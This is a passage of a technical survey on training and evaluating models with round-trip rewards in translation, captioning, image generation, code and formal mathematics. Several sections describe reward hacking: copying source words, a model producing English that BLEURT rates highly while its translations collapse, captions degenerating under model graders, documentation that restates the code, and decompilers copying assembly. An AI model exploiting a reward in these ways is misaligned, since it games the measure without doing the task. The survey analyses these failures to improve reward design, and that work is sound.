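Much of the gain didn't need reinforcement learning either. Attia and Fikri also trained the models on the same round trips with supervised learning, using the original English sentence as the correct answer for the return leg. That alone raised scores by 1.7 points at each model size. Even with GRPO, the outward translations improve only because the same weights produce both legs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding a translator for output from which the original can be recovered.

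The sample outputs show which mistakes the training corrected. Given "That's right. How is your family? how many of you are there?", the untrained model translated only the middle sentence into Russian, while the trained model translated all three. For one sentence about a Swedish agency, the untrained model repeated a single Wolof fragment hundreds of times, while the trained model wrote a complete but inaccurate sentence. A round trip is good at catching omissions and loops like these because text missing from the translation is hard to recover when translating back.

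The round-trip reward is less good at catching a small change that reverses the meaning. The trained model translated "it's not a forest either" into Russian as "it's also a forest", and the missing "not" reduces the overlap by only a few characters. The model also addressed the family in the question above with the formal Russian "your", where the human translator had used the informal one. English has the same word for both, so comparing the original English with the back-translation can't reveal the difference.

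Attia and Fikri say they monitored the outputs for copying but give no rate. Wholesale copying of the English is unlikely, since it would have lowered the scores against human references. They also checked fluency with separate language models for each language. The average log-probability of the translations rose in five languages, most in Dyula (from −17.5 to −16.4), and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

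### DuPO and other recent systems

A translation should preserve the whole sentence, so She and colleagues translated the whole sentence back and used the back-translation's BLEU score as the reward. Their translation experiments did not use the distinctive step of their method, DuPO, in which the inverse recovers only a hidden part of the input.

They trained Seed-X-7B-Instruct, a translation model with seven billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts in each of 28 languages. The test set had 50 sentences for each of the 756 directions between those languages. BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3. Scores from two neural networks trained to predict human ratings also rose, COMET from 87.0 to 89.1 and BLEURT from 72.6 to 74.6. These scores are close to those of DeepSeek-R1-0528, a far larger model. The reward used neither COMET nor BLEURT, so the gains on them are better evidence of improved translation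 than a rise in round-trip BLEU would be.

Human experts rated the final system highly, giving it an average of 3.67 out of 4, about the same as GPT-4o's 3.66. But the paper reports no human ratings for the model before training, so these scores can't establish whether the reward improved it. In addition, She and colleagues collected 7,000 translated entries from the development set of Flores, the benchmark that supplied their test sentences. The paper doesn't explain how they used these entries, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that kind of text.

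One of the paper's examples shows how much the reward depends on wording. An English sentence describes how the West lost touch with "its Greek philosophical and scientific roots" as knowledge of Greek declined. When two Chinese translations of it are translated back into English, one scores 82 BLEU and the other scores 16, which She and colleagues take as a sign that the second translation lost meaning. But the second back-translation means nearly the same thing as the original. It describes the West losing contact with "the roots of Greek philosophy and science" as its understanding of Greek fades.

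Other groups have also trained language models to translate using single-language text. *TRANS-ZERO* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improved a model's translations through self-play, combining a search over candidates with preference optimization. *Learning to Translate by Translating* (Liu, Yin and colleagues) used dual learning with a reward for preserved meaning and reported an 80% improvement over the base model, though a large percentage gain is easier to reach from a low starting score. *SSR-Zero* (2026) skips the return trip and has the model grade its own translations. With 13,000 single-language examples, a seven-billion-parameter model beat a general 32-billion-parameter model at English–Chinese translation. Adding COMET's scores, which derive from human ratings, to the reward improved it further. A round trip is thus one of several ways to train without reference translations.

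### Do round-trip scores track quality?

Researchers had disputed the value of round-trip scores long before using them to train models. People who couldn't read the target language often tested free online translators by translating a text back, and specialists warned them not to. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) tested the practice with five online systems on four texts of about 100 sentences. The BLEU scores of the forward translations and the round trips were uncorrelated (−0.04). For two of the texts, the best forward translator ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip. In a second experiment, weather forecasts, tourist phrases and a children's story were easier to translate than parliamentary debates and a tourist website, but the two groups' round-trip scores were about the same.

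A different overlap measure, the F-score, gave correlations of about 0.6 in both experiments, which Somers considered too weak to be useful. He acknowledged that he had used only automatic scores, and that human ratings of intelligibility might lead to a different conclusion.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, traced much of the old result to copying. Translation systems of that period used tables of phrases and by default copied unknown words into the output. The researchers built such systems for six language directions and ran them first with copying, then with unknown words dropped. The correlation between round-trip and forward BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 with copying and 0.99 or 1.00 without it. These figures come from very few systems, and the rank correlations without copying varied much more, from 0.20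 to 1.00, but the change of sign is still convincing. Neural translators copied about half as many words, mostly names that are the same in both languages.

Zhuo and colleagues used round-trip scores to predict how well five neural systems translated news, and found that the accuracy of the predictions depended on the starting language. For English-to-German translation, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.59 when the trip started in English and at 0.92 when it started in German. Over ten translation directions, the average correlations were 0.58 for trips starting in the source language and 0.86 for trips starting in the target language. When the trip starts in German, the English-to-German system translates last, so its output can be compared directly with the original German sentence. Round-trip scores are a better measure of the return leg than of the outward leg, which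 is the one a round-trip reward is supposed to judge. This may help explain why back-translated pairs, which also train the translator as the return leg, compete so well with the reward.

Round-trip scores agree even less with human ratings on single sentences. The best combination of them had a correlation of 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.44 for English to German. A version of COMET that needs no reference translation reached 0.47 and 0.64, and adding the round-trip scores to it raised these only to 0.48 and 0.67. For training, agreement on single sentences matters more than agreement on whole systems. GRPO requires even finer distinctions, because it compares several translations of one sentence by the same model.

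The strongest recent evidence in favour is again about whole systems. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, ranked six versions of open language models by round trips through seven languages, with another language model judging the returned English. The rank correlation with LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers, was 0.94, meaning the two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. Scores on two multilingual tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no positive correlation with the users' votes.

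### Bad translations that come back intact

Copying source words is the simplest way for a system to score well on round-trip translation without translating well. In an example from Zhuo and colleagues, one system left the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech" in its German output, and both came back unchanged. A better system correctly translated "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", but lost points because the word came back as "Biotechnology".

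Word-for-word translation works almost as well as copying, because a second word-for-word translation can undo it. In Somers's best-known example, an online system translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", using the name of a bird for "tit" and leaving "tat" unchanged. The phrase means nothing in Portuguese, but it came back as "tit for tat". In another example, a sentence about a Russian court decision became ungrammatical German and then ungrammatical English, with phrases such as "it released have has cleans made". About two thirds of the original words were still there, in the wrong order, and the BLEU score was 59 out of 100.

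Other errors disappear because translating back corrects them. Suppose a system translates "the milk is cold" into German as "das Milch ist kalt", with the wrong article. English has only one definite article, so the error can't appear in the English back-translation. A capable back-translator may also correct wrong words if the context makes the intended meaning obvious.

Translating back can also introduce errors that weren't in the first translation. "Select this link to look at our home page" was translated into acceptable Italian, but came back into English as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Using the round-trip score as a reward would discourage the acceptable Italian translation.

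### Defences

Zhuo and colleagues used several return translators: every system in a competition translates every other system's output back, and each forward translator receives its average score. They added two copying systems to three that did not copy. When each system translated back its own output, the scores did not reveal the copiers, and predicted quality correlated with true quality at −0.30. With all the return translators, the method identified both copiers every time, and the correlation rose to 0.98. The method was less useful against ordinary error. With five systems and no copiers, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52. This experiment also ranked finished systems, whereas a generator in training would have many chances to find outputs that score well with all the return translators.

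Designers of recent benchmarks try to ensure that the return translation relies only on the forward translation. *M-GATE* (2026), which sends 100 English sentences through 29 languages, requests the return translation separately so the model can't consult the original. Its designers acknowledge that the score still mixes forward and backward quality. Skorobogat and colleagues found that current models told to translate faithfully usually reproduce awkward phrasing on the way back instead of improving it. This makes repairs less of a problem in evaluation, but a model in training has no such instruction to stop it from smoothing the English if that raises its reward.

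Comparing the meanings of the original and the back-translated text, instead of their words, avoids penalizing paraphrases. *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) used this method, and its scores correlated better with human judgments than those of any entry in a 2019 competition for judging translations without reference translations. The scores also changed little when a different system translated the text back.

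The same change can be dangerous in training. Attia and Fikri replaced chrF++ with BLEURT as the reward for the smaller model on Central Aymara. The BLEURT scores of the returned English rose quickly, while the chrF++ scores of the Aymara translations collapsed. The model had learned to produce English sentences that BLEURT rated highly for reasons unrelated to translation quality. Character overlap penalizes many good paraphrases, but it is harder to raise without returning the original words.

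## Do round trips between images and text make better captions and pictures?

Training on round trips has improved both captions and generated pictures on most of the automatic benchmarks researchers have tried. Captions usually gain one to four points out of 100, and pictures gain from about three points to more than twenty. There is much less evidence from human raters. Some of the best results come from methods that test whether the input is recoverable but don't redraw the picture or rewrite the prompt.

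### Ranking captions by redrawing

To build their dataset, Bahng and colleagues collected captions for about 7,600 photographs from 11 captioning models of very different quality. They included older models that write short captions with invented details so that some captions would be clearly worse than others. Stable Diffusion 3 generated a picture from each caption, and DreamSim scored its similarity to the original photograph, which gave 398,000 comparisons between captions. In the other direction, four image generators each made three pictures per prompt. A captioning model described all twelve, and SBERT compared the descriptions with the prompt, which added 468,000 comparisons between pictures. The researchers threw out near-ties and pairs in which even the better option scored badly.

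They then trained a reward model, CycleReward, on the comparisons. It takes a picture and a caption and returns one number, r, for how well they match. For captions, the training loss has the same form as DPO's, with r in place of the log-probability terms:

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ).

The table shows how often different scores put two captions, or two generated pictures, in the right order.

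| Score | Detailed captions (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw round-trip score | 56.5 | 52.5 |
| CycleReward, trained on captions only | 58.0 | 53.5 |
| CycleReward, trained on both | 60.5 | 55.5 |
| HPSv2 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
| ImageReward | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| VQAScore | 50.2 | 64.1 |

HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from people's choices between generated pictures. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. CycleReward was the best judge of detailed captions, but the reference scores for those captions were averages from three AI models. People rated the generated pictures, and there VQAScore was far ahead, using a model 24 times the size of CycleReward.

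The same comparisons can train a generator directly. DPO on the caption pairs raised the score of Qwen-VL-Chat, an older vision-language model, from 26.5 to 30.6 on a test of detailed captioning. A dataset of the same size with preferences from GPT-4V raised it to only 28.0, but the GPT-4V preferences helped more on a hallucination test.

### Why the reward model beats its own training data

CycleReward, a reward model, beats the raw round-trip scores on both benchmarks even though it learned only from them. In their supplement, Bahng and colleagues tried to close the gap by redrawing each photograph several times with different random seeds and averaging the scores. The benefit levelled off at about five redraws, and the averaged scores stayed well below CycleReward's performance.

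One of their examples suggests why. Stable Diffusion 3 drew the caption "a red bird is next to a blue berry" correctly, but as a standard portrait with the bird in the centre. DreamSim rated the drawing as more similar to a picture of a blue bird with that composition than to the picture of the red bird. Averaging over more redraws wouldn't have fixed this, because averaging only removes random variation between drawings. The image generator fills in whatever the caption leaves out with its own defaults, which stay the same from one seed to the next.

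The reward model averages over hundreds of thousands of comparisons between different captions and pictures. Accidents of composition probably help the better caption in some pairs and the worse one in others, while accuracy and detail help fairly consistently. In an ablation that supports this explanation, Bahng and colleagues trained the model to predict the exact round-trip scores instead of which caption won, and its accuracy on detailed captions fell from 58.0% to 41.9%.

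Some of the advantage may come from BLIP, the pretrained image-and-text model underlying CycleReward. BLIP can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward uses it too and does much worse on detailed captions. CycleReward's accuracy also dropped to 52.9% when the number of photographs was cut to 1,000.

Learning from many comparisons doesn't remove a systematic error. The versions of CycleReward trained on caption pairs tend to score longer captions higher, a tendency that is much weaker in VQAScore.

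### Using the score directly as a reward

*CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) scores new captions as the model writes them, rather than relying on a fixed pool. For each of about 83,000 photographs of everyday scenes, the model writes eight captions, and a frozen Stable Diffusion 3 redraws the photograph from each. DreamSim rates how closely each redrawn image resembles the original, and GRPO trains the captioning model using that rating as the reward. All redraws of a photograph share a random seed, which reduces the effect of chance on the rewards.

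They trained four vision-language models with one to seven billion parameters. All four improved on all three captioning benchmarks. Scores rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points on CompreCap, which checks objects, attributes and relations; by 1.5 to 2.8 on CAPability, which covers nine aspects of an image; and by 1.4 to 4.0 on CapsBench, where a language model answers yes-or-no questions from the caption. Scores on a hallucination test rose slightly, by 0.07 to 0.31 on a scale of 0 to 6.

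Krestenitis and colleagues also compared their GRPO method with DPO under similar conditions, using the roughly 7,000 photographs in Bahng and colleagues' dataset. For each photograph, DPO received eight preference pairs and GRPO generated eight captions. DPO raised the largest model's CAPability score from 70.5 to 71.1, and GRPO raised it to 71.9. On CapsBench, DPO scored 74.4 and GRPO 74.5. With the collection of 83,000 photographs, GRPO reached 73.0 on CAPability and 76.4 on CapsBench, so the choice of photographs seems to matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

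Training with a poor similarity measure can make a model worse. Training with DreamSim raised a two-billion-parameter model's CapsBench score from 69.7 to 72.1, while training with LPIPS, which is more sensitive to an image's layout than to its content, lowered it to 64.1. CLIP gave a smaller gain than DreamSim on captions but a larger one on the hallucination test. Using a better image generator, FLUX.1-dev, added another 0.6 to 0.9 points to the largest model's captioning scores.

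The largest model's captions averaged 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) both before and after training, so the improvement doesn't come simply from writing more. But some of what it wrote can't have helped the redraw, such as the remark about the connection between humans and nature that ends its caption for a photograph of a snorkeller over a coral reef. As the theory predicts, the reward does little to remove statements that an image generator can ignore.

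### Testing a caption without redrawing

In *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) replaced the image generator with a search engine. They first showed how much captions leave out. A language model reading captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent vision-language model, could always tell whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, but could name the breed only 41% of the time.

Their reward uses each caption as a search query and retrieves five images from a collection of about a million. One part measures how similar these images are to the original, with each image counting half as much as the one ranked above it. The other part measures how similar the five are to one another. A vague caption such as "a dog" retrieves varied images, so similar results suggest a specific caption. A detailed caption of the wrong thing would also score well on this second part, because it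 doesn't use the original photograph. In one test, training raised the share of a photograph's objects that Qwen2-VL-7B mentioned from 62% to 72%, while the share of mentioned objects that were correct stayed at 81%.

The main alternative to a round trip is to reward a caption for being useful. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the caption to a language model that can't see the image and asks it multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is the share it answers correctly, plus a term that penalizes very long captions. Large vision-language models write the questions and supply the answers. A filter keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so general knowledge isn't enough to answer them. Round-trip scores can be corrected by subtraction for inputs the inverse model can guess, and this filter is a stricter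 version of that correction.

With this reward, the captions of a three-billion-parameter model became as useful for answering questions as those of a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Average accuracy across 11 benchmarks rose from 39.9% to 48.3%. These tests take nearly the same form as the reward, so they favour the method. On a separate caption benchmark, the coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. The reward has the same weakness as redrawing, since it penalises a false statement only if it leads to a wrong answer.

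The best evidence that the captions improved is that they make better training data. Yang and colleagues had their model recaption the images in two existing datasets and trained new vision-language models on the recaptioned data. Average scores on 12 benchmarks were 2.0 and 2.8 points higher than with the original captions.

They also tried the simplest alternative, using a model to grade the captions. One grader gave short captions higher scores, and the captions shrank until they contained little more than the word "description". With another grader, which scored long captions higher, the captions filled with passages that had little to do with the image. Both graders did much worse than the question-based reward.

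*CycleCap* and *CapRL++* train and test different models on different benchmarks, so their gains don't show which reward is better. *CycleCap*'s redrawing needs only photographs and an image generator. *CapRL++*'s questions require large models that already understand the images well, and some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from those models.

### From prompt to picture and back

For pictures the trip runs the other way, and a captioner usually acts as the inverse. Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained Janus-Pro, a small "unified" model that both interprets and generates images. Their cycle reward is

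1 − LPIPS(real photograph, generated picture) + SPICE(prompt, new caption).

A frozen captioner writes the new caption, and SPICE compares it with the prompt by the objects, attributes and relations they mention. Only this half of the reward is a round trip, because the LPIPS half compares the picture with a real photograph that came with the prompt. The LPIPS half therefore requires paired data, and it penalizes a good picture whose composition differs from the photograph's.

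*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) used only unlabelled photographs. The model captions a photograph, draws a new picture from the caption and then captions the new picture. The cycle term averages the similarity between the two captions and the similarity between the new picture and the first caption. A second term rewards matching answers to the same questions about the photograph and the new picture.

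Both groups tested each term separately. The table gives scores on GenEval, an automatic benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The "other term" is the question-answering term for Thawkar and colleagues, and a direct measure of how well parts of the picture match words in the prompt for Jiang and colleagues.

| Study | Before training | Cycle term without the other | Other term without the cycle | Both |
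|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 73.0 | 76.2 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Thawkar and colleagues | 84 | 84 | 85 | 87 |

In the first study, the cycle term produced most of the gain. In the second, it produced no gain by itself but added two points when combined with the questions. Neither study measures the effect of recaptioning alone, because both cycle terms also include a direct comparison. The question term of Thawkar and colleagues is arguably a round trip too, since it goes from photograph to caption to picture and then compares the photograph with the picture by asking questions about them.

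A recaptioning reward depends on which details the captioner mentions. If the prompt asks for a green umbrella and the picture shows one, a caption that says only "a woman with an umbrella" lowers the reward. The likelihood reward of Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures how well the picture predicts the prompt's own words. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when the image generator CogView used caption likelihood to select among its own pictures.

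Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL, another unified model, and raised its GenEval score from 84.0 to 88.3 using a separate vision-language model as the inverse. The score rose to 89.5 when the part of BAGEL that interprets images did the scoring instead. Both versions gained about ten points on short prompts from TIIF-Bench, a test of how well pictures follow instructions. The method also raised the score of Qwen-Image, a stronger image generator, from 32.4 to 60.1 on the harder GenEval 2.

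How the inverse was questioned made a large difference. Asking a model to rate each picture from 1 to 5 lowered BAGEL's GenEval score to 77.7, and using the probability of "yes" to a question about the prompt gave 83.1. A larger inverse wasn't always better. Within one model family, the score was 87.8 with an 8-billion-parameter inverse, 88.3 with 30 billion and 86.8 with 235 billion. Huang and colleagues suggest that basic captioning ability, which the reward depends on, stops improving at a moderate size. They think BAGEL's own scoring worked well because both of its parts learned from the same data.

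Most of the likelihood reward's apparent advantage over AlphaGRPO, an earlier system, came from the training algorithm. AlphaGRPO breaks each prompt into small questions and checks the picture against them, and it reached 85.0 on GenEval. When Huang and colleagues trained with AlphaGRPO's reward and their own preferred algorithm, the score was 88.0, only 1.5 points below their best result.

### What the scores leave out

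According to Bahng and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 processes at most 77 tokens, so they cut every caption in their dataset to that length. *CycleCap* uses the same image generator, but its largest model writes captions about five times that long on CompreCap. Text beyond the generator's limit can't affect the reward, whether it is true or false. *CapRL++* penalizes only captions longer than 2,048 tokens.

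**Text and numbers.** In one pair from Bahng and colleagues' dataset, the caption "a crowded street with neon lights" beat a better, much fuller one that quoted the words on a neon sign, because the image redrawn from the fuller caption was a worse match. Numbers pose a similar problem. Stating that there are 13 people doesn't improve a caption's score if the image generator draws a vague crowd either way. Even so, *CycleCap* raised its largest model's score for counting objects from 60.7 to 65.1. Round-trip training improved counting less in image generation. When Bahng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on their picture comparisons, its score for colours rose from 37.0 to 42.4, but its score for numbers rose only from 44.8 to 45.2.

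A wrong number lowers the likelihood reward only a little, because it mainly affects the probability of a single word and the reward is averaged over the whole prompt, which may be long. Huang and colleagues tried three ways of adjusting each word's score before averaging. Two slightly improved results on long prompts, but all three worsened the other results, so they kept the plain average.

Winoground tests whether a score can match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Random scoring would get everything right in one example out of six (16.7%). The raw round-trip score was fully correct on 13.5% of examples and the combined CycleReward on 13.3%, compared with 44.8% for VQAScore. A reward that can't tell these captions apart does little to train a generator to convey who does what to whom.

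**A round-trip reward misses whatever its comparison ignores.** DreamSim is more sensitive to the foreground of an image than to the background, so a caption that describes the background well may get little reward for it. SBERT is sensitive to the style of a text as well as its meaning. The question-based reward misses any detail that no question covers. When the reward is for pictures, the captioner can also invent details that cause a faithful picture to be ranked lower, and an image generator can learn to produce pictures that mislead the captioner.

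### Agreement with people

Bahng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on human preferences. They took 1,000 pairs from each of five preference datasets, two for captions and three for pictures, and checked how often each score agreed with the recorded choice. The raw round-trip score agreed 55% to 61% of the time and the combined CycleReward 61% to 68%, where chance would give 50%. GPT-4o did about as well as the raw score on captions but agreed with only 25% of the choices in one picture dataset. That is so far below chance that it looks more like a fault in the test than a real difference in taste.

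In another experiment, Bahng and colleagues compared human labels with round-trip labels. They took the pictures and prompts used to train ImageReward, replaced the human choices with round-trip preferences, and trained a model of the same design. On human-rated pictures, the new model chose correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for ImageReward. The round-trip labels were slightly worse but required no human raters.

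Bahng and colleagues point out that cycle consistency mainly measures whether information is preserved, while people also care about style and aesthetics. This probably explains part of the remaining difference. The gains reported for *CycleCap* and by Huang and colleagues were measured on automatic benchmarks, so they don't show whether people would prefer the new captions and pictures.

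## What changes when the output is code or formal mathematics?

A round trip that starts and ends with code can be scored by running both programs and comparing their behavior instead of their text. This avoids the loose similarity scores used for round trips in translation and captioning. Sometimes an exact program can also replace the error-prone inverse model. For example, when a model recovers source code from machine code, a compiler can turn the result back into machine code. But a compiler doesn't check whether people can read the source code, and in mathematics, a proof checker doesn't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended.

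### Round-trip correctness

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used round trips to test language models on code that has no human-written problem statement. A model sees part of a file with a few lines highlighted and describes those lines in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace the lines with a comment containing the description, and the model writes the missing code. The trip succeeds if the project's own unit tests, small programs that check particular results, still pass. The score is

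RTC(x) = E[sim(x, G(F(x)))],

where sim is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The average is over three descriptions of each piece of code, with one new implementation of each.

A model can often infer the missing code from the code around it. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the test with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the model's description. They subtract this baseline from the round-trip score, much as one can subtract log q(x) from a likelihood reward, and call the difference the forward lift. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the best model they tested had a round-trip score of 40.2% and a lift of 30.4 points, so most of its successes depended on its descriptions. The weakest model had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help.

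Across seven models, round-trip correctness had a correlation of 0.96 with pass@1, the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt from a human-written description. The correlation was also 0.96 on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems. But pass@1 measures only the return leg, in which a model turns descriptions into code. Round-trip scores in translation also agreed best with the quality of the return leg, so the high correlation is weak evidence that the descriptions were good.

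For edits to existing code, only exact matches counted as successes. An edit leaves most of the code unchanged, so a model that changes nothing still gets a high overlap score. Gemini Pro reproduced 12.9% of edits exactly, while its average BLEU score, which measures overlap, was 73.7.

### Training on the score

Allamanis and colleagues warned that a model trained on this score might learn to recite the code instead of describing it. *BatCoder* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on a similar score and used a strict format to limit what the documentation could contain. The model writes eight pieces of documentation for a function, then rewrites the function from each. Every piece must contain a description, an example input and output, and the function's first line. A filter removes anything after that line, so the model can't append the rest of the function.

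The reward is a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on graphs of which parts of a program depend on which others rather than on running the code. For the documentation, the system multiplies this score by a format score of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests or a compiler are available, but many functions in public repositories have no tests. The graph comparison makes it possible to train on these functions, though it can penalize correct code that solves the problem differently.

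The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after training, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Benchmark | 3B: before | After | 7B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 73.8 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| HumanEval+ (more tests) | 68.3 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| MBPP (Python) | 73.0 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Ruby | 0.0 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 13.0 |
| Go | 33.8 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 39.0 |

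The larger model solves three more of the 164 HumanEval problems. The Ruby gains are much larger, but the starting scores are suspiciously low for models that solve a third of the Go problems. The required documentation looks much like a HumanEval problem, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

The Ruby experiments also suggest that rewarding the first leg matters. When Xu and colleagues trained the smaller model only to write code from its documentation, without rewarding the documentation, it solved 1.9% of the problems instead of 10.6%. Supervised training on pairs made by the original model reached 6.2%, whereas in translation synthetic pairs had done about as well as the reward. But the code comparison covers only one programming language and one model size. Because both legs share the same weights, practice at writing Ruby documentation may itself have improved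 the model's Ruby code.

Unlike GRPO, *BatCoder* compares each reward with the average over a large buffer of samples from many functions. Documentation with almost no information can therefore earn an above-average reward if the function is easy enough for the model to guess the code from its name. Subtracting a score for the name alone, as in the forward lift, would correct this.

### What the score lets through

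Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect on documentation with a Ruby function that logs a user in. Before training, the model described the function's purpose in general terms. Afterwards, it wrote that the function visits the login page, fills in the email and password, and clicks the button. The new documentation mostly restates the code line by line, though it does make the function easier to rebuild, and the researchers consider it an improvement. Allamanis and colleagues had listed this kind of description as a common error because it emphasizes individual operations and neglects the underlying logic. Their 128-character limit discourages long step-by-step descriptions, whereas *BatCoder* allows responses of up to 1,500 tokens. Xu and colleagues also left out the KL penalty, which they found too restrictive, so only the format rules kept the documentation close to ordinary writing.

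**Weak tests.** In the 2024 study, about 40% of the code passages first sampled from open-source projects could have been deleted without making any test fail. The researchers discarded these passages, but the tests for the rest may still miss rare cases. In *BatCoder*, the larger trained model solved 137 HumanEval problems under the original tests but 126 under HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests, so about 8% of the apparent successes were wrong.

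When the same model describes code and then rewrites it from the description, it can resolve ambiguities correctly without ever specifying the intended behavior. Suppose a function removes duplicates from a list and keeps the first copy of each item. The model describes it as "remove duplicates", then writes code that also keeps the first copy because its code usually does. The tests pass, but a programmer who reads the description might keep the last copy. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps so that one model's poor descriptions would not count against another model's coding. In one of their examples, the phrase "discard the oldest element" led the model to remove an item that the original code had only looked at. The tests still passed because that kind of list drops its oldest item automatically.

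*QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a system for writing code in the circuit-design language Verilog, includes a theorem that if a trip from code to text and back always preserves the code's behaviour, both legs must be correct. The theorem relies on an assumption about how the two models relate code to text. Without such an assumption, two models that both used "ascending" to mean "descending" would be a counterexample.

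### Decompilers

A compiler turns source code into machine code, discarding the comments and usually the names of local variables. A decompiler tries to recover readable source code from the machine code, which helps security analysts study programs whose source they don't have. In the round trip, the decompiler turns machine code into source code, and the compiler serves as the inverse by turning it back. The compiler can't adapt to the decompiler during training, and it doesn't repair the decompiler's mistakes as a capable back-translator would.

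The first goal was decompiled code that a compiler would accept. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to repair the output of IDA-Pro, a commercial decompiler. But an empty function also compiles, so this is a weak test. *LLM4Decompile* (2024), which introduced a family of models trained to decompile, also ran the recompiled functions on tests. Comparing the machine code directly would be stricter, but different compilers and settings produce different instructions from the same source.

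Recompilation can't check the names. Consider a function that adds tax to a price:

`int add_tax(int price, int rate) { return price + price * rate / 100; }`

A decompiler might name a function's two inputs `a` and `b`, or even `temperature` and `altitude` when they represent something else. The recompiled code behaves identically and earns the same reward either way, although the second pair of names would mislead a reader. Recompilation also doesn't distinguish a clear loop from an equivalent tangle of jumps. Many C compilers accept assembly instructions inside a source file, so a decompiler could pass by copying the original instructions into one.

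Developers therefore add other rewards for readability. *SoK* (2026), a survey of source-code recovery, covers RLDecompiler, which uses reinforcement learning with a multi-part reward, and SK2Decompile, which first recovers a program's structure and then its names. D-LiFT fine-tunes a model using a score for code quality. The compiler provides no information about whether a name is good, so judging one requires a reference, such as the original source code, or a model of what people find readable.

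### Checking what a formal statement says

Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. They don't check that the theorem is the one the user meant to prove. The same problem affects verified software. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order.

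Such errors are common when language models write the formal version. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested systems that translate mathematics into Lean. A review of 145 rejected statements from seven systems classified 132 as translation errors. Many were obvious, such as writing a statement that was true regardless of the mathematics.

A back-translation check turns the formal statement into English and compares the result with the original. In one example from Amster and colleagues, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last. A model given only the specification described it accurately, and a second model detected the mismatch.

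The researchers tested this method on 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements. A third of the formal statements were rewrites that preserved the meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits. The table shows the average of the percentage of correct statements accepted and the percentage of wrong ones rejected. Dafny is a language for verified programs.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
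|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement came from accepting more correct statements. For Lean, back-translation accepted 87% of correct statements, compared with about 70% for the direct judge that had the list, but it caught only 88.4% of wrong statements, compared with 95.9% for that judge. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong theorems might therefore prefer the direct judge. The advantage of back-translation also shrinks with better models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with a single direct comparison, and with the list it came within a point of one version of the back-translation method.

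The back-translator must not see the original requirement. When Amster and colleagues showed it the requirement, the share of wrong statements caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, probably because its descriptions followed the requirement instead of the specification.

Other tests give lower detection rates. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, altered Lean statements in controlled ways and set each method to raise false alarms on 3% of correct ones. Back-translation caught 58.9% of the altered statements, including 61% of those with a missing hypothesis. A direct judge caught 63.3% overall. These errors were probably harder to spot than the ones Amster and colleagues used, many of which were outright negations of the original theorem.

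Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, compared back-translation with a direct judge on model-written statements labelled by people. Back-translation had 93% precision and 50% recall, compared with 73% and 100% for the direct judge. The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether these figures refer to statements accepted as correct. If they do, back-translation was usually right when it accepted a statement but rejected half of the correct ones. Yu and colleagues trained their translator with reinforcement learning, but the reward came from a direct judge and Lean's syntax check, without a round trip.

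### How a missing hypothesis survives

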